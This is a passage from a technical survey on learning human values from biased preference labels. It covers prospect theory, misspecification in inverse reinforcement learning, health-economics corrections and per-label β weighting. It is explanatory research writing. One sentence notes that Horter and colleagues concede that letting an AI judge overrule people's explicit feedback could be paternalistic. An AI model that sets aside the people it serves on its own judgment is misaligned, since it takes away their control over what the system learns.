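| 5% | $100 | $100 |
| 50% | $1,000 | $409 |
| 100% | $2,000 | $900 |

The learner can use this method without the values of β or λ. Raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model split evenly at the same price whatever β is, and λ cancels as it did in the phone example.

The last row is the most informative because prospect theory gives a certain loss a weight of 1, so the price equals the value of the photos. But that weight is an assumption too. Someone who valued the photos at $2,000 and treated a certain loss as only 45% certain could also give the answers in the right-hand column, and we rule that person out only because they seem absurd.

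The curvature of the value function adds another ambiguity. Consider gambles that pay a prize with probability p and nothing otherwise. With the value function v(x) = x^α, the sure amount that a person finds equally good is

c = x × w(p)^(1/α)

Someone with the 1992 parameters and someone who uses true probabilities but has an α of about 0.70 instead of 0.88 both value an even chance of $100 at $37. They also agree about an even chance of $10 or of $10,000, because both always value an even chance at 37% of the prize. But a 5% chance of $100 is worth about $10 to the first person and $1.42 to the second, and a 95% chance is worth $77 to the first and $93 to the second.

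Even varying the probability isn't always enough. *Theory as data compression* (2026) uses a more flexible weighting function, w(p) = exp(−δ(−ln p)^γ), which has two parameters. Substituting it into the equation above gives

c = x × exp(−(δ/α) × (−ln p)^γ)

When a gamble has only one prize, the answers depend on δ and α only through their ratio, so someone with δ = 1 and α = 0.88 gives the same answers as someone with δ = 0.5 and α = 0.44, for every prize and every probability. Telling them apart requires a gamble with two prizes. With γ = 0.65, both people value an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $41. But if the gamble pays $50 instead of nothing, the first person values it at $72 and the second at $82. *Theory as data compression* treats a model's flexibility as depending on the questions as well as the formula, because a poorly balanced set of questions can favour the wrong model.

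Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by fixing part of the model in advance. *Preference Robust Generalized Shortfall Risk Measure Based on the Cumulative Prospect Theory* (2021) treats the person's weighting functions as known and infers a value function from pairwise choices. If the assumed weights are wrong, the inferred values will be wrong too. For example, if the rater with the photos treats 5% as 8%, the photos are worth $1,250 to them, but a learner that uses the 1992 weights would infer a value of $900.

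### Learning by watching and learning by intervening

A learner can use these methods only if it can choose the questions. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what an AI system can learn about a user's bias by watching the user's choices and by intervening.

Suppose a user keeps choosing between two restaurants, one of which serves a good meal 90% of the time and the other 50%. The user learns from experience but misperceives some meals. They recognise a good meal as good with probability u and mistake a bad one for good with probability v. A restaurant with a true success rate of μ therefore seems to them to have a success rate of

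u × μ + v × (1 − μ)

With u = 0.8 and v = 0.1, the restaurants seem to the biased user to succeed 73% and 45% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that an unbiased user, choosing between restaurants that really succeed at those rates, would produce each sequence of choices with exactly the same probability as the biased user. An observer who sees only the choices therefore can't do better than guess whether the user is biased, however long they watch.

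This bias may do little harm, though. As long as u is greater than v, the better restaurant still seems better, so the observer would recommend the right one. The bias would matter if the observer had to decide whether either restaurant was worth the money.

Confirmation bias is more dangerous. Biechy and colleagues model a user who is more likely to see a bad meal as good the more they trust the restaurant. They prove that such a user has some chance of going to the worse restaurant forever. An observer can detect this bias by making the user's favourite restaurant serve several bad meals in a row. An unbiased user would leave, but a biased user who was confident enough initially would stay. The same test doesn't detect every fixed misperception. If v is 0, for instance, the user sees each bad meal correctly and reacts like an unbiased user. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an observer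 could detect confirmation bias just by watching.

The test works because it only has to distinguish two kinds of user, who learn by the same known rule and differ only in perception. A real person might stay with a restaurant after ten bad meals because it is next door. Like the photo example, the result supports the conclusion that changing the situation can reveal a bias, but only after we have excluded most other explanations.

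### Which wrong assumptions are harmless?

Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no realistic model of human behaviour will be completely accurate, except perhaps in very narrow settings. It's therefore important to know how much a wrong model distorts the inferred reward.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact definition of a harmless error. A person with true reward R* behaves according to some process g, but the learner assumes a different process f. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward R_H that would explain the behaviour if f were correct:

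f(R_H) = g(R*)

The assumption f is robust to g if R_H is equivalent to R* whatever the true reward is. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. Under the weaker one, the two rewards have the same best policies. Under the stronger one, they rank all policies in the same order. (The definition also requires that the learner would succeed if f were correct, and that it never sees behaviour that f makes impossible.)

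They applied this definition to the three most common models in inverse reinforcement learning. In the Boltzmann model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value.

| What the learner assumes | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal: the person always takes a best action | None | None, and the ranking is ambiguous even without an error |
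| Boltzmann | Any, if every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy: the person maximises reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong size for the bonus |

The optimal model is fragile because it assumes people never make mistakes. The Boltzmann model still works under many biases if we care only about the best policy. Suppose answers A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1, a Boltzmann-rational person picks them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. If a bias changes these figures to 60%, 10% and 30%, the learner still identifies A as best but wrongly ranks C above B, which matters when A isn't available. If raters pick the needless phone insurance 62% of the time, the learner gets even the best option wrong, because it treats their most common choice as the best one.

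Skalse and Abate's theorem that a wrong β is harmless is compatible with the evidence that overestimating β is especially harmful, because the theorem assumes unlimited data and no other errors. Under those conditions, a wrong β only scales all the rewards by the same factor. When the labels are few and noisy, or are combined with other evidence, it also affects how much each choice counts. And in RLHF, scaling up the rewards has the same effect as weakening the penalty on drift.

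The theorems apply to systems that learn by watching people act, not directly to those that learn from raters comparing answers. They also show that the learner has to know how much the person discounts the future. Suppose a reward function gives 90 points for entering a room and takes away 100 for leaving it one step later. For someone who multiplies the next step's rewards by 0.9, the two cancel, so the room doesn't affect their choices. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 therefore can't tell whether the true reward function includes this bonus and penalty. But a visit to the room is worth −5 points to a planner that uses 0.95, and 10 points to one that uses 0.8. If the bonus and penalty are scaled up enough, even a tiny error in the discount factor makes their combined effect outweigh all other rewards.

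A wrong belief about probabilities causes a similar problem. Suppose heads wins 1,000 points and tails loses 1,000. Someone who believes the coin is fair has no reason to care whether it is flipped, but if heads comes up 51% of the time, each flip gains 20 points on average. Skalse and Abate point out that some of these problems disappear if the learner has good reason to consider only a narrower set of rewards. For example, it could rule out rewards that include enormous hidden loans, because few people's values are likely to include them.

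### How large can the error be?

The 2023 results classify two rewards only as equivalent or not, which doesn't separate small errors from large ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore measures the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1. The paper proves that under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward, including the Boltzmann model, a very small change in behaviour can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. It also proves that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can produce a distance of at least 0.5.

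This is partly because the distance ignores how strongly a person prefers one option to another. Suppose one person prefers A to B by 0.001 and another prefers B to A by 0.001. With β = 1, the first chooses A 50.025% of the time and the second 49.975%. Their behaviour is almost identical, but the distance between their rewards is 1, the maximum. A learner that mistook one person for the other would get the ranking backwards, yet each person would lose almost nothing by their own standards. The theorem therefore shows that accuracy can't be guaranteed, but not that small modelling errors usually do serious harm.

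Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they also start with a worst case. They prove that when actions are continuous, such as settings on a dial, a learner's model can be arbitrarily close to a person's actual behaviour and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. In their example, the person wants a setting near 0 but overvalues an extremely narrow range at the other end. The model is nearly right because the person almost never chooses a setting in such a narrow range. But if the learner happens to see one choice from that range, it infers that the person wants a setting near 1. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the bias has to coincide exactly with the observed actions.

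Their positive result relies on a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the log-probability of the observed choices, viewed as a function of the reward parameters, must form a single peak that curves downward everywhere by at least some amount c. The average squared error in the parameters is then at most

(2/c) × D

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the person's choice probabilities are from the model's predictions at the true reward. With unlimited data, the reasoning is short. The learner picks the parameters that fit best, and these can't improve on the fit of the true parameters by more than D. But moving a distance d away from the peak reduces the fit by at least (c/2) × d². So (c/2) × d² can't be larger than D.

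For example, suppose a rater compares two answers, A is better by 1, β is 1, and the learner considers only reward differences between −1 and 1, so c is about 0.197. If the rater's bias shifts the difference they perceive to 0.9, D is about 0.001, the bound on the error is about 0.10, and the actual error is 0.1. If the bias shifts it to −0.5, as in the phone example, D is 0.27, the bound is 1.67, and the actual error is 1.5. The bound holds in both cases, but it ensures a small error only when the model is already nearly right, and an expected-utility model may not be nearly right for choices about small risks.

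The condition can also fail in ordinary situations. Hong and colleagues describe a small maze in which going up is the best move when the reward parameter is low or high, but not in between. The probability of going up therefore has two peaks, so the proof doesn't apply.

Hong and colleagues tested whether a learner infers a player's reward more accurately when its model of the player is more accurate. They used simulated mazes and Lunar Lander, a game in which a player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Some simulated players underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, some were short-sighted, and some were still learning to play. In each case, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the player's behaviour came closer to the learner's model. The researchers also collected flights from 10 people, who often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity, and trained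 a program to imitate them. The learner's model of the player mixed near-perfect flying with this imitation. The larger the imitation's share, the more accurately the learner inferred where the player was trying to land.

These experiments are encouraging, but the tests were fairly easy. The learner had to infer only one number each time, either the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad. Mixing the learner's model with a copy of the human behaviour also guarantees that the model improves steadily, whereas a psychologist's new theory might fix one error and introduce another.

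Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for assuming that only one reward fits the data, which is rarely true. This assumption explains much of the disagreement about discounting. Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the discount factor causes only a limited change in behaviour, and so in the inferred reward. But in Skalse and Abate's proof, small errors are dangerous because of hidden loans, which cannot exist if only one reward fits. Hong and colleagues' bound can also be very loose. In a maze with five actions, rewards of up to 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, it allows D to be as large as 500, which is too large to be useful. The evidence that small errors in discounting are tolerable therefore comes more from their experiments than from this bound.

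### Options the person never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person had in mind. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger one in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both would infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

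A robot's mistakes about which options a person considered don't always do harm. Freedman and colleagues prove that if the person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options, and the robot is equally likely to mistake either set for the other, the effects cancel out on average. The worst errors in their simulations came when the robot wrongly included the best option among those the person had considered. In one simulation, the person considered only paths that ended at a goal, and so crossed lava that another path would have avoided. The robot treated the safer path as one they had rejected, and learned a badly wrong reward.

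Preference labels avoid the simplest form of this problem because both answers are on the rater's screen. But a rater who skims a long answer may miss a warning in its last paragraph, and the reward model would treat their choice as a judgement about that warning too.

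## Does modelling the bias recover the right reward?

A learner with a model of a person's biases can infer the person's values from their choices. Health economists have done this with real people's answers since 2001, and AI researchers have done it with simulated people. The method works well when the model is roughly right. But correcting for a bias that people don't have can do as much damage as ignoring one they do have, and researchers know little about how chatbot raters misjudge risk.

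### A correction from health economics

To compare treatments, health economists score illnesses from 0 (death) to 1 (full health). One method is the standard gamble. A person imagines having the illness for life and considers a treatment that cures them with probability p and otherwise kills them. The researcher varies p until the person finds the treatment as good as living with the illness. If people weight outcomes by their true probabilities, the illness has a score of p. Someone who wants at least an 85% chance of a cure therefore gives the illness a score of 0.85.

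Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference*, explains why such scores tend to be too high. People underweight large chances of a cure and see death as a loss compared with living with the illness, so they demand better odds than the illness warrants. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory*, had already proposed a correction. They use prospect theory to interpret people's answers, but calculate expected utility from the corrected scores to recommend a treatment.

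Suppose the illness has a true score of U, and the person's reference point is living with it. A cure is then a gain of 1 − U and death is a loss of U, so the person is indifferent when

w⁺(p) × (1 − U) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × U

Solving for U gives the corrected score:

U = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p))

With the 1992 parameters, an 85% chance of a cure has a weight of 0.65 and a 15% chance of death has a weight of 0.22. The corrected score is 0.65 / (0.65 + 2.25 × 0.22), or about 0.57. This could change a doctor's advice, because a treatment with a 70% chance of success is worse than living with an illness that scores 0.85 but better than living with one that scores 0.57.

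The same approach would fix the collision penalty in the lobby example. At a 1% risk, the expected-utility learner estimated that a bump was as bad as a 969-second delay. A learner that allows for the raters' loss aversion and probability weighting gets the correct figure of 100 seconds. The table shows what happens if the learner always corrects with the 1992 parameters but the raters have different ones. The correct figure is 100 seconds in every row.

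| Raters | Estimate without correction | Estimate with correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 parameters | 969 | 100 |
| λ of 1.31, 1992 probability weights | 564 | 58 |
| No loss aversion, 1992 probability weights | 431 | 44 |
| No distortion | 100 | 10 |

The correction still helps in the second and third rows, although it overshoots. With undistorted raters, it makes the robot treat a bump as a tenth as serious as it is. The result is worse still if the raters learned about the risk from experience and underweighted it. In the earlier example of raters who watched 50 clips, the uncorrected estimate was below 50 seconds, and the correction would reduce it to about 5 seconds.

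### Does the correction work on real people?

The corrected score also depends on the reference point. In *Correcting biases in standard gamble and time trade-off utilities* (van Osch, Wakker and colleagues, 2004), an uncorrected score of 0.85 becomes 0.57 if people compare everything with the illness, 0.65 if they compare it with death, and 0.78 if they compare it with full health.

To see which version fits best, they compared 43 people's corrected scores for six arthritis conditions with their scores from the time trade-off. In this method, people say how many years of healthy life they would accept in place of the rest of their life with the illness, so it involves no probabilities. The version with death as the reference point matched best. But van Osch and colleagues had good reason to think that people used the illness as their reference point, because the instructions told them to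 imagine it as their present state. The version based on the illness gave lower scores than the time trade-off. They suggest that time trade-off scores are also too high, since loss aversion makes people reluctant to give up years of life. If so, a close match with the time trade-off is not evidence that a correction is right.

Lipman, Brouwer and Attema (2019), in *QALYs without bias?*, measured the loss aversion and probability weighting of each participant instead of borrowing the 1992 parameters. They analysed the answers of 97 students and corrected both kinds of score. These are the averages for one fairly mild condition:

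| | Standard gamble | Time trade-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.750 | 0.665 | 0.085 |
| Corrected with each person's measured weights | 0.506 | 0.492 | 0.014 |
| Corrected with standard curves fitted to each person | 0.598 | 0.496 | 0.102 |

The measured weights almost eliminated the difference, which is good evidence that prospect theory explains much of it. But fitting standard curves to the same people's answers, including the 1992 weighting formula, left the difference as large as before. Two methods can also agree on a wrong answer, especially when both corrections use the same λ and assume the same reference point. The official Dutch score for this condition is 0.876, and the correction moved the students' scores further from it. Lipman and colleagues attribute much of the initial gap to their young, healthy sample and call for tests on the general public.

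Engineers could run a similar check on the lobby robot. Without a correction, questions about 1%, 10% and 50% risks give collision penalties of 969, 484 and 243 seconds. If the learner uses the right probability weights, its three corrected estimates should agree. This check can't detect a wrong λ, because λ scales all three estimates by the same factor. If the raters' λ is 1.31, a learner set to 2.25 would get 58 seconds for all three risks.

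Prospect theory also doesn't help with every kind of question. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2005) compared five ways of asking 65 students about illness. Prospect theory fitted better than expected utility when one option was certain, but no better when both were risky. The paper suggests this may be because the students overweighted small probabilities less than people usually do. Many pairs of chatbot answers also present two risky options, such as two medicines that both have side effects, so a correction based on choices between a gamble and a certainty may not suit them.

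### Temptation and false beliefs

People also reveal their values through a series of actions, where other biases matter. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, infer the preferences of people who have false beliefs or who discount the future inconsistently. They use Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each explanation and updates it according to how well the explanation predicts the person's choices:

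P(values, beliefs, bias | choices) ∝ P(choices | values, beliefs, bias) × P(values, beliefs, bias)

One of their cases is a person who passes a tempting shop on the way to a place where they would rather eat. Suppose they value a meal at a café at 15 and a doughnut at 6. They discount hyperbolically, so a reward R that is t minutes away feels worth R / (1 + t). This makes immediate rewards especially attractive.

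| Destination | Walk from home | Value felt at home | Value felt at the door of the second doughnut shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest doughnut shop | 6 minutes | 0.86 | |
| Second doughnut shop, on the main road to the café | 10 minutes | 0.55 | 6.0 |
| Café, by the main road | 12 minutes | 1.15 | 5.0 |
| Café, by a back street | 14 minutes | 1.00 | |

At home, the person thinks the café by the main road is the best choice, but when they reach the second doughnut shop, they value the doughnut more and go in. A learner that assumes people are rational would conclude that the person prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues call people naive if they don't foresee this change of heart and sophisticated if they do. A sophisticated person would take the back street to avoid the temptation, and a learner that doesn't account for temptation would interpret this detour as a mistake.

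The naive person's route is evidence that they prefer the café, because someone who preferred doughnuts would have gone to the nearest shop. Suppose the learner starts with an 80% probability that the person prefers doughnuts and 20% that they prefer the café but give in to temptation. If a doughnut lover would end up at the second shop 5% of the time and a tempted café lover 90% of the time, seeing the person there raises the probability that they prefer the café from 20% to 82%.

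A false belief could produce the same route. Someone who loves doughnuts might walk to the second shop because they wrongly think the nearest one has closed. To rule this out, the learner would have to see what they do on a day when they know it is open. The example also assumes that 15 and 6 are the person's real values and that the pull of a nearby doughnut is a distortion. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a learner can't do without normative assumptions of this kind.

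Evans and colleagues also showed people the choices that their model had analysed. People explained the choices by systematic errors, as the model did, and seemed to allow for these errors when judging what the chooser preferred. This is evidence that the model's inferences about others resemble people's, though people could be wrong about what someone else wants. According to the Future of Life Institute, the researchers also planned to compare their algorithms' inferences with people's judgements about their own preferences, which would be a stronger test.

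### Learning the bias from data

Evans and colleagues had to specify the possible biases in advance. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried to learn the biases instead in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They trained a neural network to imitate a person's planning, which let them search for the rewards that would make the network behave as the person did.

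They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough to identify the rewards, so they tried adding two different assumptions:

- **Some rewards are known.** The network learned how a person plans from 7,000 tasks with known rewards. The researchers then kept the network fixed and inferred the rewards in 1,000 other tasks.
- **The person is close to optimal.** With no known rewards, the network first learned to imitate a simulated optimal planner. The researchers then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

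The tasks were 14-by-14 grids with walls and seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. The simulated people included naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted planner who noticed only nearby rewards, and planners who overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would go as intended. An optimal planner served as a comparison, and each type had a version that made random errors. The table shows the reward a perfect planner would collect using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

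| Simulated person | Network assumes optimal | Network assumes noisily rational | Network learns bias, some rewards known | Network learns bias, no rewards known | Exact planner, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Naive, with random errors | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
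| Overconfident, with random errors | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, learning the bias worked better than assuming that people are optimal or noisily rational. But the network only approximates planning, which made it less accurate. When the person was optimal, replacing the network with an exact planning calculation raised the score to 98.1%. Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

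Their full results are more mixed than this conclusion suggests. The exact planner beat both learning methods for every biased person who made no random errors, even though it ignored the bias. The researchers suggest that these people usually reach the best square eventually, which reveals where it is. But the exact planner did very badly with most people who made random errors, so its average was well below both learning methods' averages. An exact planner with a suitable allowance for random errors might have done well throughout, but they didn't report results for one.

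Without its initial training on an optimal planner, the second method inferred rewards that earned only 2.6% of the maximum. Yet this version predicted 72.4% of an optimal person's moves in new grids, more than any other version. An engineer who judged the versions by how well they predicted behaviour would therefore have chosen it. Jacob Steinhardt and Evans had warned that machine learning is good at predicting what it can observe but may still get hidden quantities such as preferences wrong.

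### When a biased person reveals more

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found that a biased person can reveal more about the reward than an optimal one if the learner models the bias correctly.

The study modelled each bias by changing one part of the Bellman equation, which defines optimal planning. In this equation, the value of a situation is the immediate reward from the best available action plus the discounted value of what follows, averaged over the possible results. For example, inflating the probability of good results makes a person optimistic, and looking only a few steps ahead makes them short-sighted.

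In one simulation, a driver wanted to merge into a lane that contained two slower cars. The learner had to infer which of four weights the driver put on keeping up speed. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between the two cars whatever the weight, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about it. A driver who planned only three steps ahead tried to overtake by leaving the road if the weight was high enough, and otherwise also merged between the cars. The learner typically gave the true weight a probability of 25% (chance level) with the far-sighted driver and 50% with the short-sighted one.

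Random errors can be informative for a similar reason. A perfectly rational person always picks an option worth 1 over an option worth 0, and would do the same if the better option were worth 2, so a learner can't tell how much they value the better option. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, a noisy person picks the better option 73% of the time in the first case and 88% in the second. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks an optimal person's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward, while a noisy person's exact choice probabilities identify it completely. To infer the reward from those probabilities, the learner also has to know β.

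Chan and colleagues also tested eight kinds of bias or noise in 20 small, randomly generated worlds. Seven of the eight had at least one setting that made people more informative than an optimal planner. The exception was a bias modelled on prospect theory but without probability weighting. It made losses count for more than gains and large amounts count for less than their full size. So there is little reason to expect loss-averse raters to reveal more than rational ones, even to a learner with the right model.

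The advantage disappears if the learner wrongly treats a biased person as noisily rational. Suppose a short-sighted person takes a nearby prize worth 2 and never notices a distant one worth 4 to them. The learner initially assigns equal probability to the distant prize being worth 1 or 4. If it assumes the person would go to the distant prize 95% of the time if they valued it at 4, and 5% of the time if they valued it at 1, its probability for the true value falls from 50% to 5%. A learner that modelled the short-sightedness would have stayed at 50%, because the person would take the nearby prize either way.

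In Chan and colleagues' simulations, this mistake often left the learner worse off than if it had ignored the person's behaviour. An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. Learners that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength, or the wrong kind of short-sightedness, usually did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. This agrees with the lobby example, where correcting with a λ of 2.25 helped even when the true λ was 1.31.

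### From small worlds to chatbot raters

Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. Tung and colleagues also simulated their users. Kwon and colleagues fitted prospect theory to real people's choices. They tested how well the model predicted those choices and how the robot behaved when using it, but not whether it recovered what people valued.

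Researchers could test this more directly by telling people what to value. In Knox and colleagues' delivery game, hitting a sheep cost $50. If players compared routes with a stated 1% chance of hitting one and weighted losses and probabilities by the 1992 formulas, an expected-utility learner would infer a cost of about $485. A learner that modelled the bias correctly should infer about $50. The test would still assume that players valued the payoffs as stated.

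For chatbots, an engineer could adapt Shah and colleagues' first method by measuring raters' biases on questions with a known standard, such as whether to insure a $400 phone, and then using those biases to interpret the same raters' labels on other questions. This works only if raters misjudge both kinds of question in the same way. Lipman and colleagues' students distorted probabilities much less when they thought about years of life (median γ of 0.92 for gains and 0.84 for losses) than Tversky and Kahneman's students did with money (0.61 and 0.69). Suppose raters judge a 1% risk to health with the parameters of Lipman and colleagues' median student, including a λ of 2. If the engineer corrects their labels with Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 parameters for money, a harm with a true severity of 100 would appear to have a severity of only about 43, and the chatbot would give medical risks too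 little weight.

The correction also needs the probability and size of each outcome, which most chatbot answers don't state. Without them, the engineer can't tell whether a rater overweighted a risk, underweighted it or never thought of it.

Biases that depend on a measurable feature of the text are easier to model. Zhang and colleagues' formula for typicality bias adds α × log π_ref to the true reward, so an engineer who knows α can subtract it. In the coffee joke example with α = 0.1 and k = 0.1, the bias raised the share of the most typical joke from 40% to 53%, and subtracting the term would bring it back to 40%. If the engineer overestimated α at 0.15, the most typical joke's share would fall to 33%, and the least typical joke's share would rise from 10% to 16%. The subtraction also assumes that typicality has no value of its own.

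Learning an unknown bias directly from chatbot labels is harder. Shah and colleagues' first method needs questions with known answers, which are rare on contested subjects such as politics or personal advice. Their second method starts from the assumption that people are nearly right, which doesn't help when most raters make the same mistake, as they do with the needless phone insurance.

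## Can biased labels be weakened or better questions asked?

A developer can reduce the influence of biased labels without modelling how a rater thinks. But the developer can't tell which labels are biased from the labels alone, and has to rely on something else, such as a calibration test, an AI judge or their own decision. The developer can also ask questions that make probability weighting irrelevant, though these are harder to answer than "Which is better?"

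### A separate β for each kind of feedback

The simplest improvement is to measure how reliable people are instead of setting β to 1. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues did this for three kinds of feedback: demonstrating a task, comparing two attempts, and stopping a robot partway through. They gave simulated people four goals that the learner already knew, collected five pieces of feedback on each, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. The learner then used that β to infer an unknown goal.

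Measuring β helped most when people made many errors, because overestimating people's reliability does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose A is better than B by 1, but a rater clicks B by mistake. For a learner deciding whether A or B is better by 1, that click multiplies the odds in favour of B by exp(β), which is 1.6 if the learner assumes a β of 0.5 and 148 if it assumes 5. If the rater is careful, assuming a low β only makes the learner slower to become confident. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise developers who can't measure β to guess low.

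They also simulated three biases in people who demonstrated a task. Measuring β helped when people were short-sighted or cared mainly about the most intense moment, though a learner given the exact bias often did much better. It didn't help with optimists, who overestimated the chance of good results. Optimism is the closest of the three to probability weighting, because it changes the probabilities that people plan with.

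A study with seven real people supported the main result. Slippery controls made demonstrations difficult, and measuring β improved what the learner inferred from them. Measuring β made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped especially when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request, because comparisons can be more informative than demonstrations when people are unreliable.

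For the phone insurance question, a calibration test would show that raters pick the better answer only 38% of the time. No positive β fits that result better than 0, so the learner would set β to 0 and treat every label on such questions as random. It would no longer learn the raters' mistake, but it would also ignore the 38% of labels that were right.

### A separate β for each label

Horter and colleagues try to keep the good labels and mute the bad ones. An AI judge reads the question, both answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The label then gets its own β:

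β = σ(s × (t − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, t is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and s controls how sharply it falls. In the main experiment t was 0.40 and s was 30, so the formula works almost like a switch.

To see why a low β mutes a label, let d be the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. The penalty for the label is −log σ(β × d). Training reduces the penalty by increasing d, and it pushes with a force equal to the slope of the penalty:

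β × σ(−β × d)

At the start of training d is about 0, so the force is β/2.

| Judge's estimate that the choice is biased (D) | β | Force on the scores at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.998 | 0.499 |
| 30% | 0.953 | 0.476 |
| 40% | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 50% | 0.047 | 0.024 |
| 60% | 0.002 | 0.001 |

Suppose three raters choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With β fixed at 1, training settles with the biased answer scoring 1.10 higher, which reproduces the 75% majority. Lowering β to 0.5 for everyone widens that gap to 2.20. But if the judge estimates D at 50% for the three biased choices and 30% for the correct one, training settles with the correct answer about 2.6 higher. If the judge mistakenly swaps these estimates, the biased answer ends up about 4.9 higher.

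However, a low β can't reverse a label. If all four raters chose the biased answer, it would still get the higher score, so the method works only if some raters avoided the bias.

### Learning from labels that are mostly wrong

Horter and colleagues tested the method on CogBias, a collection of about 30,000 questions designed to reveal cognitive biases in language models. For each question, they paired the least biased answer, which they counted as correct, with the most biased one. They generated the preference labels by rule, without human raters. In the main experiment, three-quarters of the labels favoured the biased answer. They fitted a reward model to these labels, used it to train Mistral 7B, and tested the trained model on 2,900 new questions. Before this training, Mistral answered 42.4% correctly.

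| Labels for the biased answer : labels for the correct answer | Correct after training with β fixed at 1 | Correct after training with a β for each label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 : 1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 : 1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The results for fixed β are direct evidence that a policy can learn a bias from its labels and amplify it. Raising the ratio of biased to correct labels from 1:1 to 3:1 cut the share of correct answers from 47.9% to 1.8%, even though a quarter of the labels still favoured the correct answer. The formula for the ideal policy predicts this, because when the penalty on drift has a strength of only 0.04, a score advantage of 1.10 is enough to make the biased answer almost universal. Ordinary preference data would probably have a weaker effect, because every question in this experiment was designed to trigger a bias.

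Other fixed values of β (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9) and random values did no better than β = 1. Adjusting β for each label also helped a second model, Qwen3-8B, which improved from 45.8% before training to 60.0% after training on 3:1 labels. The method didn't noticeably harm Mistral's performance on a separate test of truthfulness.

The judge has to assess the rater's choice, not just the question. On a smaller dataset of 205 questions, Horter and colleagues tried lowering β for every label on a tempting question, whatever the rater had chosen. The trained model got 9.4% right, about the same as with a fixed β (9.9%). When the judge assessed only the choice, the model got 54.6% right. A rater who avoids a common mistake provides an especially useful label, and the first method lowered β for those labels too. These percentages are rough because the test had only 21 questions.

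### How much does the judge contribute?

The judge for CogBias was another version of Mistral 7B, used to pick the more biased of two answers. For some biases, it was wrong more often than right. Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where this happened, and reversed the judge's verdicts for those biases. The judge then picked the more biased answer 82.2% of the time.

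The method worked only for biases on which the judge was accurate. For the 21 biases on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the share of correct answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For the four on which it was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues also added random noise to the judge's estimates until its accuracy fell to 57%. They calculated that the adjusted values of β would still do slightly more good than harm, but didn't retrain a model to check.

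So the judge and the 20 examples supply the verdict missing from the labels. A developer with a judge this accurate could let it choose the better answer and skip the raters. Horter and colleagues compare their method with fixed and random values of β, but not with a model trained directly on the judge's verdicts, so we can't tell how much the labels added.

Like any AI grader, the judge would be less reliable when an answer doesn't mention its risks. It might also treat a reasonable dislike of risk as a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's explicit feedback could be paternalistic.

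### Subtracting a preference that raters share

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, avoid the need for a judge by asking the developer to name a feature that shouldn't count, such as length. Their method extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. Each rater gets a bias parameter b, and the chance that the rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 becomes

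σ(r₁ − r₂ + b × (δ₁ − δ₂))

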